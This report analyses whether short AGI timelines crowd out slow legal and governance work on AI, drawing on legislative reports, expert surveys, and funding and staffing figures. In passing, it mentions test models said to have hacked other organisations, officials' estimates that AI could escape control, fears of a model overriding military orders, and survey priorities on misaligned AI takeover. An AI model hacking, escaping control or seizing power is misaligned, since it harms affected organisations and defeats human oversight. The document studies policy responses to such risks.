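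Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of AI committees in 18 US states. Discrimination or toxic content appeared in 61% of the reports. None discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a risk that appeared in 48% of the research papers used for comparison. The reports also covered benefits in more depth than risks, and mentioned no risks in agriculture. They described AI as unavoidable, and New Jersey's report warned against waiting to adopt it. As in Leach's hearings, enthusiasm for AI seems to draw more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction does. States may, however, leave catastrophic risks to the federal government.

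Bills show a similar pattern. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), bills on frontier or foundation models made up 2.9% of state AI bills and those on AI safety another 5.4%. Government use of AI accounted for 14.6%, automated and high-risk decisions for 11.7%, and employment for 9.6%. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, drew the most legislative activity this year. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them, and 14 states passed companion chatbot laws or similar ones. Republicans had full control of eight of those states and Democrats of six.

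Counting bills gives a minor amendment the same weight as a bill that occupies a legislature for months. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and worry that concern about these risks is already locking in policy. They cite SB 1047, which they describe as alarmist, and a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction. But California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the speech had no legal force.

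The EU's AI Act would be a better example for the critics, because its rules for general-purpose models already apply while most of its rules for hiring and credit systems do not. The EU appears to have put future AI first, but late standards and pressure from companies can explain the delay even if fear of AGI played no part.

Members of the US Congress have raised present and future AI risks in the same meeting. At an April 2026 round table described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), one member asked about AI-generated pornographic images of real people, and another worried that a model might stop the armed forces from using lethal force. In August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) released a letter requesting immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that models they were testing had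 hacked other organisations. A critic could have called such hacking a speculative future risk in 2023, but it was a present harm by the time of the letter.

Researchers now have some of the data they would need for a direct test. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses an MIT project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents on how fully they cover each of 24 types of risk. The underlying archive includes most federal AI laws and bills since 2020. Researchers could check whether discrimination and privacy received less coverage than expected from earlier trends after talk of AGI surged in 2023, and again as forecasts shortened in 2026. They would have to separate the effect of that talk from the effects of better models and a new president. The data would also leave out bills that were never written, such as a bill on hiring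 software that staff might have drafted if they hadn't spent 2024 on SB 1047.

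## What do surveys show about the priorities of people who expect AI soon?

Surveys of people who work on AI's risks can record when they expect AGI, which counts of bills and hearings can't show for legislators. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees when they expected AGI and which kinds of work needed more resources. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, a small event for leaders in work on risks to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

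Most respondents expected AGI within ten years, but only 15% chose technical safety research when asked what most needed more support, placing it tenth of 14 options. The leading answers were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. These answers are evidence against the view that expecting AGI soon simply drives people out of law and policy.

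### What the attendees expected and wanted

The organisers defined AGI as one or more AI systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than a person. AGI would arrive when such systems became possible, even if employers had not yet bought them. Because the definition includes physical jobs such as building and barbering as well as office work, meeting it would require capable robots. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the definition had covered only computer jobs.

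| | Year with a 50% chance of AGI | Year with a 25% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 2033 | 2030 |
| Mean answer | 2034 | 2030 |
| Range | 2027–2045 | 2026–2040 |
| Number who answered | 59 | 48 |

Whether these count as short timelines depends on how much probability a person has to put on an early date. Only 22% of the attendees, about 13 people, gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. But at least half of those who answered the second question gave it a 25% chance by then, which is high for something that could automate most jobs.

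The organisers then let each person pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 who answered, about nine included technical safety research. One attendee explained their choices by pointing to a possible "shot across the bow", a crisis serious enough to alarm governments but not to end civilisation. The attendee wanted people to prepare in advance so that governments would respond well, which is a reason to work on institutions even if the crisis comes soon.

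Attendees made similar suggestions in their memos for the summit. They proposed crisis plans and exercises that simulate the world after AGI, and widely agreed that companies' voluntary safety commitments needed independent oversight.

The question was about additional resources, so the answers don't show how attendees would divide the whole budget. Someone could think technical research was the most valuable work and still leave it out because it already had plenty of support. The categories also don't separate work by lead time. "Policy and governance" covers both a one-year campaign for a bill and six years of research on liability, so an attendee who wanted more resources only for campaigns like that would have ticked the same box as one who wanted them only for the long research.

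### The one split by timeline

Attendees also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into several areas, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They most wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, where a person or small group uses AI to seize power, perhaps permanently. It scored +0.78 on average, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the future good and not just avoid catastrophe, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, where AI itself seizes control, scored −0.14.

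Within that last average, attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. This is the only question for which the organisers published answers separately by timeline.

The disagreement is about whether to work on misaligned AI or human takeover, and people can work on either danger through engineering or law. MIRI, for example, works on misaligned AI through policy. An engineer who tests whether a model secretly obeys one company executive is doing technical research against a human takeover. So we can't infer from this disagreement whether people with shorter timelines prefer technical research to legal work.

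The survey does fit the link MacAskill and Taylor made between early dates and work on preventing takeover. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100. The median estimate of that probability was 25%. The correlation was weak, at −0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. In a sample of 59, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time.

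The organisers didn't publish sub-field choices by timeline, which is the most important comparison here, and the totals are consistent with almost any pattern. The published median and quartiles imply that between 15 and 29 attendees expected AGI by 2032. If all nine people who chose technical research were in that group, they made up about 30% to 60% of it and nobody with a later date chose technical research, which is what we would expect from crowding out. If all nine expected AGI after 2032, the pattern would be close to the opposite.

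### Who came, and what they had read

One commenter on the published results objected that the summit had selected people who already shared a set of views common in effective altruism and a few well-known AI safety offices. The commenter guessed that these people represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The organisers' reading list included widely read memos in which prominent people argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The commenter thought that polling the attendees afterwards and reporting that leaders agreed would therefore mostly amplify what those prominent people already believed.

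The organiser who replied agreed that an event on existential risk would select for such views and that the memos probably had some influence. But the organisers began ranking memos by attendees' votes soon after the memo site opened, and the ones on human takeover did well. The organiser also thought that many people had filled in the survey before reading the memos, but didn't have full data to confirm this.

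The reading list could explain why human takeover scored so highly. It less obviously explains the low rank of technical research, unless the memos also convinced attendees that power grabs were mainly a policy problem.

A second commenter named several groups with their own views on AI risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. The second commenter was more worried that the averages combined the few people who set the field's direction with many who didn't. If funders follow those few, the average attendee's priorities may be a poor guide to where money goes.

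The first commenter also found the phrase "on the margin" confusing. The organisers had asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each danger "on the current margin". Some attendees may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one danger meant less for another. A slightly negative score for misaligned AI would then be unsurprising and wouldn't mean that attendees thought the danger was small.

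Another reader pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. AI ethicists would also be rare at a summit on existential security. This affects what a survey can show about priorities, as well as its median date. If everyone in a survey expects AGI between 2027 and 2045, researchers can't learn from it what people who expect AGI in 2080 would rather fund.

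### Advocacy instead of research

That summer, the head of a policy think tank used the February survey to argue that additional effort in the field should go to persuading policymakers rather than to research. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, companies already know of helpful safety practices but don't follow them, and governments don't force them to. The writer thinks a catastrophe may be only a few years away and that little has been done about the survey's priorities. They acknowledge an interest, because their think tank does this kind of advocacy.

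The essay's complaint about research covers policy research as well as technical work. It estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and warns readers that probably nobody will read their 50-page paper. Following this advice, our lawyer would drop the liability research and start meeting legislators. Short timelines would then crowd out slow legal work in favour of fast political work, and a survey that ranked "advocacy" first would be consistent with that.

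The writer also thinks policymakers expect AGI too late, because politicians rarely prioritize a problem they expect to arrive after they leave office. If so, expecting AGI soon could lead officials to do more legal work, even as it draws specialists away from slower legal research.

The writer's team searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation to show how seldom people in global AI governance mention the most extreme risks. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 15 and "takeover" in one. But the writer says many think tanks discuss extinction freely in private and avoid it in public, and admits their own think tank did too. Public documents are therefore a poor guide to when organisations expect AGI, and a confidential survey is more likely to get an honest answer.

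### National security officials

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 people who work on or study national security. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years' experience. Sixty-three percent expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, similar to the forecasts of the summit's attendees.

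The respondents thought the most important gaps in America's defences against AI were institutional: slow responses, inadequate legal frameworks and poor coordination. They also said that nobody had set up a mechanism for acting on a warning that AI was escaping control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would escape control within ten years was 33%, although the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. They broadly supported guardrails but had little confidence that institutions could deliver them.

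This is good evidence that people can expect AGI soon and still care about law. The Hugging Face break-in can't explain that concern, because the last answers arrived on 15 July, six days before OpenAI published its account of the incident. But the respondents chose careers in government, and they may have worried about slow agencies long before they thought about AGI. The headline results are for the whole group, so they don't show whether the 63% cared more about legal frameworks than the rest did. Someone can also think legal frameworks are inadequate without giving up another job to improve them.

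The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say they chose the sample to avoid a strong bias in either direction.

### European policy experts

The European experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) also doubted that governments could keep up. The study used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that explores where experts disagree. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds between April and June 2024. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of charities and think tanks.

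In the first round, 81% of the experts thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. They still wanted governments to regulate. In the second round, the experts rated six ways to keep the EU's AI rules up to date. Money and staff for the authorities that enforce the rules came first, with 84% calling this somewhat or very important. Amending the rules as technology changed came second, and writing standards with industry came fifth.

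Although these experts gave standards a low rating, in the same round they rated standards bodies slightly above treaties as a forum for international cooperation. They were more opposed to leaving the work to companies, and 80% rejected the idea that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself through standards, conformity checks and codes of practice. Campos and Ace had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar doubts about governments.

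About 86% of the experts wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030, but only 28% thought they were likely. The lead-time argument involves the same distinction between what would be good and what is likely. Someone choosing a job has to weigh both, but Ojanen and colleagues didn't ask the experts where they would put their own time.

The survey also had no question about when AGI would arrive. Believing that AI will develop faster than legislators can respond is similar to believing in short timelines, but a person could think that ordinary chatbots are already developing too fast for legislators. Only 12 people answered both rounds, so the 81% who worried about speed in the first round were not all the same people who prioritized enforcement in the second. All the respondents were experts on AI policy, so a lawyer who had left the field because it seemed hopeless would probably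 not have been invited.

### AI researchers

Surveys of people who build or study AI include many more sceptics about AGI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics. About 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Those who agreed more strongly were more likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated (a correlation of 0.33) and that safety work often wasted time (0.30).

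The experts who thought AGI too distant to worry about were somewhat less interested in safety work of any kind. This supports the idea that expecting AGI soon draws people into the field. But the statement that AGI is too distant to worry about combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. Someone could reject it because they expected AGI in 2028, or because they expected it in 2070 and thought that soon enough to worry about.

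The "timelines" results in Field's survey record when people thought humanity *should* build AGI, not when they expected it to be built. An expert who answered "eventually, but not soon" might have expected AGI the following year. These preferences had almost no relationship with whether people thought AGI was too far away to worry about. About one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and Field did not ask whether safety work should be technical or legal.

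*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable and a quarter disagreed. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, 5% of those who agreed mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Among those who agreed, 2% mentioned hype, compared with 10% of those who disagreed.

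The believers were also more likely to name privacy (5% compared with 2%). Privacy is a present problem that data protection law already covers, so taking AGI seriously evidently didn't stop these researchers from caring about such problems. But they were much more likely than other researchers to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and people who want speed may not welcome new laws. Believing that AGI is inevitable also doesn't mean expecting it soon, since someone can be sure it will come and expect it in 2100.

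In some surveys, experts rank research topics in detail, but law isn't among them. For *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts rated 105 technical research areas in AI reliability and security for importance and for how easily researchers could make progress. *Expert Survey* lists tests for dangerous capabilities and better oversight of AI agents among the most promising. An expert who rated such tests highly might have been thinking of a future law that would require them, so high ratings for technical research don't always mean that experts give legal work low priority.

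### What people said in 2023

AI safety experts already disagreed in 2023 about whether to hurry. The Centre for Effective Altruism contacted 54 of them for a survey before its Meta Coordination Forum that year, and 19 replied. Justen, Base and Li report that about five thought the next few months were an especially good time to influence policy. About eight preferred to pace themselves because they expected good opportunities to continue for five to ten years.

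Some of the experts favored an immediate sprint on policy work. Their reasons included short timelines, the British AI safety summit and the American election. Those who preferred a steadier pace expected more chances to influence policy later and thought the field was still immature. Technical and governance specialists largely agreed on whom to recruit. Both groups ranked information security experts at or near the top and current policymakers in their top three or four. Each group had only 11 people, and three people belonged to both, so small differences between the groups mean little.

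The best-known surveys of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, asked when advanced AI would arrive and how likely catastrophe was. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for such forecasts treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how much they disagree. The 13-year shift in a single year is a reason to repeat the surveys with the same people each time.

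### A survey that could settle the question

A better survey would sample a wider group than the summit's, including technical researchers, lawyers, AI ethicists, standards drafters, officials and funders, as well as people who had recently left each kind of work. A survey of only those who still work on AI law would miss anyone short timelines had already driven out.

Each person would estimate the chance that AGI arrives by 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050, using the same definition of AGI throughout. They would also say how likely they think it is that governments could change the outcome, and what they thought about regulation before they formed an opinion on AGI.

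People would then report how they had spent the past year. Half of them, chosen at random, would be told to assume that AGI arrives in 2028, and the other half would be told to assume 2040. Everyone would then divide 100 points among types of work, with separate options for legal work that produces results within five years and legal work that takes longer. Any large difference in how the two groups divided the points would probably come from the assumed date.

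The table gives invented averages for two of the possible results.

| Type of work | Assuming 2040 | Assuming 2028, if legal work shrinks | Assuming 2028, if legal work speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Legal work that pays off within five years | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Legal work that takes five years or more | 40 | 20 | 15 |

In the first case, legal work as a whole falls from 60 points to 40 with an early date. In the second, the total stays at 60 but most of the slow work disappears. The February survey would have recorded no change in the second case, because it put all policy and governance work in one category.

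It would also need more people. If 15% of those with long timelines and 30% of those with short timelines gave priority to technical research, researchers would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The total, 240, is about four times as many as in the summit survey.

People who come to believe that AGI will arrive in 2028 may not do what they said they would do in that case. The researchers should therefore repeat the survey every year with the same people, and compare those whose forecasts have changed with those whose forecasts haven't. The AI Futures Project sharply revised its forecast in November 2026, which suggests that a second round early in 2027 would find many respondents who had changed theirs. The researchers could then check respondents' answers against the jobs they had taken and the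 grants they had made.

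## How have funding and staffing changed as forecasts shortened?

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest funder of AI safety work, expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which includes training people and starting organisations. It committed $351 million to this work in 2025 and $168 million in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It gave shorter timelines as one reason for the increase.

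The announcement has no figure for governance. If Coefficient's governance grants have grown less than sixfold since 2024, they have shrunk relative to its funding for this other work, though they may still be larger than they were then.

### Where the grants went

Subtracting the $351 million from Coefficient's total AI spending in 2025 doesn't give a reliable figure for governance. Its main AI fund lists only $324 million of grants for that year, less than the amount to be subtracted, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that helps donors fund projects. Adding a second fund, which covers several kinds of catastrophic risk, leaves $58 million, but much of that may not have gone to governance. The public database is also incomplete, and omits a $160 million grant from 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

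Field-building is also hard to classify, because the same course can train both a researcher who studies how models work and a lawyer who drafts bills. Coefficient groups all field-building with technical work and security.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical research grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If the larger totals include all of these grants, technical research grew from 27% of that portfolio to 45%. Funding for security and field-building grew much more slowly, from $122 million to $194 million.

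The table adds other large funders from Manifund's digest. Some figures are estimates, and money that passes through two funders can appear twice.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical research only | $46m | $157m | No figure |
| Coefficient Giving, technical research, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | Less than half the 2025 figure | Over $60m | About $200m (an earlier target) |
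| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41m | $35m | $64m |
| Macroscopic | No figure | $30m | Up to $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | None | $250m expected |

Manifund doesn't divide these totals between technical research and governance, but the funders' programmes give some clues. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, an investor whose priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and certification of data centres. Macroscopic's only named AI programme is on governance. Astralis, which expects to move about $100 million in 2026, funds international cooperation in Asia and governance work in Europe, and its grantees include LawAI's European team. The OpenAI Foundation's AI programme covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, model safety, and AI's effects on young people.

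SFF's 2026 round had three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. SFF expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom track but gave $31 million. Grants in any track could support an engineer or a lawyer, so the track totals don't show how funding was split between technical work and work on law, standards and institutions.

Individual grants suggest that governance organisations receive less than technical ones. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records a 2025 grant from Coefficient of $11.5 million over two years to the institute, a think tank whose subjects include policy, standards and international governance. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. These are only two grants, and they may not be typical.

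### Who works on what

Headcounts suggest that governance work has grown faster than technical work. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that the equivalent of 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on everything else, mostly policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. The non-technical share had risen from 25% to 45%.

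Some of that rise probably comes from better counting. In McAleese's newer data, technical staff grow by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Working backwards at those rates gives roughly 340 technical and 230 non-technical workers in 2022, so the non-technical share would already have been 40%. This is only a rough check, because McAleese also found that linear growth fitted the non-technical numbers well, and linear growth has no constant percentage rate.

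One version of McAleese's list sorts 489 non-technical workers by the kind of organisation that employs them.

| Kind of organisation | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 223 | 46% |
| Research | 161 | 33% |
| Advocacy | 79 | 16% |
| Forecasting | 20 | 4% |
| Whistleblower support and monitoring of companies | 6 | 1% |

"Governance" here covers quite different jobs. It includes 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which mainly does research, 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 85 at government bodies in Britain, the EU and the United States. None of these government bodies existed before 2023, and they account for a good part of the growth since 2022. Governments created them for their own reasons, regardless of what AI safety specialists thought about timelines.

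The list has no category for legal scholarship, and that version of it leaves out LawAI. The only two organisations with "standards" in their names are AI Standards Labs, with two workers, and CAISI, the American testing centre, with ten. Most of the people who draft Europe's harmonised standards wouldn't appear in such a list, because they work for businesses, universities and other organisations that don't specialise in AI safety. The headcounts therefore can't show whether slow legal work has grown or shrunk.

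Organisations that do both technical and non-technical work are also hard to classify. McAleese puts the forecasting group Epoch AI in both lists, with five technical and 20 non-technical workers, and also divides the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. MIRI moves from one list to the other in 2024, after it changed strategy.

McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations and then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed workers dealt with the risks in question. Another reader, from a technical research centre, said its entry should have been about 18 people, not 10. Both corrections would lower the non-technical share. The count also omits academics who work on safety under another name.

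The count also stops in September 2025, before Coefficient's largest increase. Since then, BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, has grown from 6 to 20 staff in six months, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Neither figure shows whether governance has kept its share.

### The dispute over research and advocacy

Short timelines could also change how governance money is divided. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, announced that it would have to close unless it found new funding within 30 days. Its usual donors had not provided the money to continue, and it later shut down.

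Green-Lowe argued that AI developers have bad private incentives, that people already understand these incentives fairly well, and that changing them takes political effort. Green-Lowe therefore wanted the field to immediately make advocacy its central activity and give it more staff than research.

In a 2026 essay, the think-tank head estimated that there were 3.6 American governance researchers for each advocate, which points to the same imbalance. In McAleese's list, the ratio depends on who counts as a researcher. It is about two to one with only the "research" category, and nearly four to one with the "governance" category added, excluding the three government bodies. Many people in the governance category do more than research, so four is probably too high, but researchers clearly outnumber advocates either way.

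*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* explains why more papers may not produce more laws. Congressional staff barely have time to skim headlines, and most governance research is several steps away from a policy that could go into a bill. Companies can hire former staffers as lobbyists, while groups with less money have to be persistent and trustworthy to get staff to listen.

The post also acknowledges that a funder might still prefer research, because a failed research project usually just wastes effort, while a failed campaign can make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in bad rules. It argues that funders who see a real chance of transformative AI within five years have to take such risks, and that many of them behave as if it were decades away. If it is right, the crowding out ran opposite to the usual charge, with slow policy research taking money from fast political work because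 funders did not act on short timelines.

Funders had another reason to start with research. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an early account of its grants, Open Philanthropy expressed doubts about which policies would help. It funded research centres, scholarships and advice to governments. A funder with those doubts could reasonably pay for research into what to advocate before paying for advocacy, though that is harder to defend once there are bills to support.

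Donors can also turn down an advocacy group because they dislike its strategy or doubt its results, so one group's trouble raising money is weak evidence about support for advocacy in general. Longview supported American policy advocacy in 2025 because it considered the area underfunded. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over several kinds of grant, including those close to policy. Such friction can keep money away from advocacy whatever the managers think about AGI.

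### Election money

Advocates for AI regulation had far more money a year later, though most of the new money went into elections. Leading the Future, a political network that wants lighter federal rules, started in August 2025 with support from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it raised more than $50 million by the end of 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network claimed over $140 million by April 2026.

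Public First, which wants stricter rules, started a few months after its rival. Its advocacy group, Public First Action, had raised over $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54m | Over $63m |
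| Candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the $63 million is Public First's own figure. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a CNBC count of official filings up to 20 October. In that count, groups that favour stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million on federal candidates, and Leading the Future had spent $34 million. Spending in the last two weeks and on state races could explain some of the difference between the two sources' figures. Leading the Future had a better success rate partly because many of the candidates it chose had safe seats.

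Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First's side spent far more on the race than its opponents did, but Bores lost by about four percentage points.

Most of this money doesn't appear in grant databases, because American charities can't support candidates for office. A researcher who counted only foundation grants would therefore underestimate spending to influence AI law. Public First's midterm spending alone was about as large as SFF's 2026 main round of 115 grants.

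The donors' beliefs about AGI are only one possible explanation. Investors in AI companies may want light regulation regardless of when they expect AGI to arrive. Public First's organisers attributed their June surge to a backlash against the other side's spending to defeat candidates who favoured regulation. Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections.

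Most of this work is also very fast. An election campaign ends on a fixed date, and a new member of Congress can vote on a bill within months. None of it pays a lawyer to study liability doctrine for six years, though some of the winning candidates may write laws that need such research.

### What funders say about timelines

Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote in March that people with short timelines had predicted AI progress much more accurately than he had. But he didn't want to bet everything on short timelines. Coefficient was spreading its money and supporting work that seemed useful in many futures.

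One Coefficient Giving team, led by Claire Zabel, plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years. Her staff profile describes the job as finding and starting projects that would be especially helpful in that case. The funder's other AI teams plan for a range of possible dates. In September, the head of its AI and biosecurity grants said that most of the work was worth doing even under long timelines. By the funder's own account, shorter forecasts led it to give more money, and faster, but not to abandon slow work.

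Speed may still favour technical research. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth, so it is making larger grants and has cut the number of people who must approve each one. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Its call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, typically offered between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals*. It would take 80 one-year governance grants of $2 million each to match Coefficient's single grant to Resolution. A funder in a hurry could favour organisations that can absorb a lot of money, even if it never decided that law matters less.

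Coefficient has also recruited Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so it isn't withdrawing from the subject.

### Other reasons for the same trend

Coefficient's technical team gave a different reason for tripling its grants in 2025. It said better models had made safety experiments more useful, so research was now short of money and people, and no longer of good ideas. That would have been a reason to expand even if Coefficient had expected AGI in 2050.

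Donors also had more money to give. Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by September 2026, nearly as steeply as its AI grants. Fears about AI probably explain part of that rise, but Coefficient is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare, where short AI timelines are a less obvious reason to hurry. It expects the AI boom to produce many new philanthropists and wants organisations to be ready for them.

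SFF's growth in 2026 shows how much one donor can change a trend. Nearly all of the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder. Tallinn's share was $34.1 million, almost the same as the $34.3 million of grants SFF recommended in 2025. Moskovitz is also one of Coefficient's two main backers, so the new money came from a donor already in the field.

Computing costs distort comparisons of funding for technical research and governance, because lawyers have little use for large computing budgets. If a laboratory and a legal institute each spent $5 million on salaries at similar rates of pay, and the laboratory spent another $5 million on computing, it would receive twice as much money for the same number of people. Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger computing budgets, and in October Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years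 to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Political changes over the same period would have affected governance's share even if nobody's forecast had changed. Britain, the EU and the United States set up AI bodies that hired governance staff, which would raise that share. The 2024 American election made some kinds of federal policy work look less promising, which would lower it.

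Grant records would be more useful for studying timelines if funders published how long each project needed to have an effect, because the length of a grant is a poor substitute. Redwood's grant lasts two years and Epoch AI's three, so grants outside governance can be short too. Some funders commit for longer. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised AI safety €50 million over three to seven years, some of it for work on international agreements. Short grants can also support slow work if the funder keeps renewing them. The research training programme MATS received its first grant from Coefficient, for $250,000, in 2019, and its cohorts have grown from five fellows to about 100.

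A lawyer who took the six-year post on a two-year grant would need two renewals to finish the research. At each renewal, the funder would decide again whether enough time remained, based on its forecast that year.
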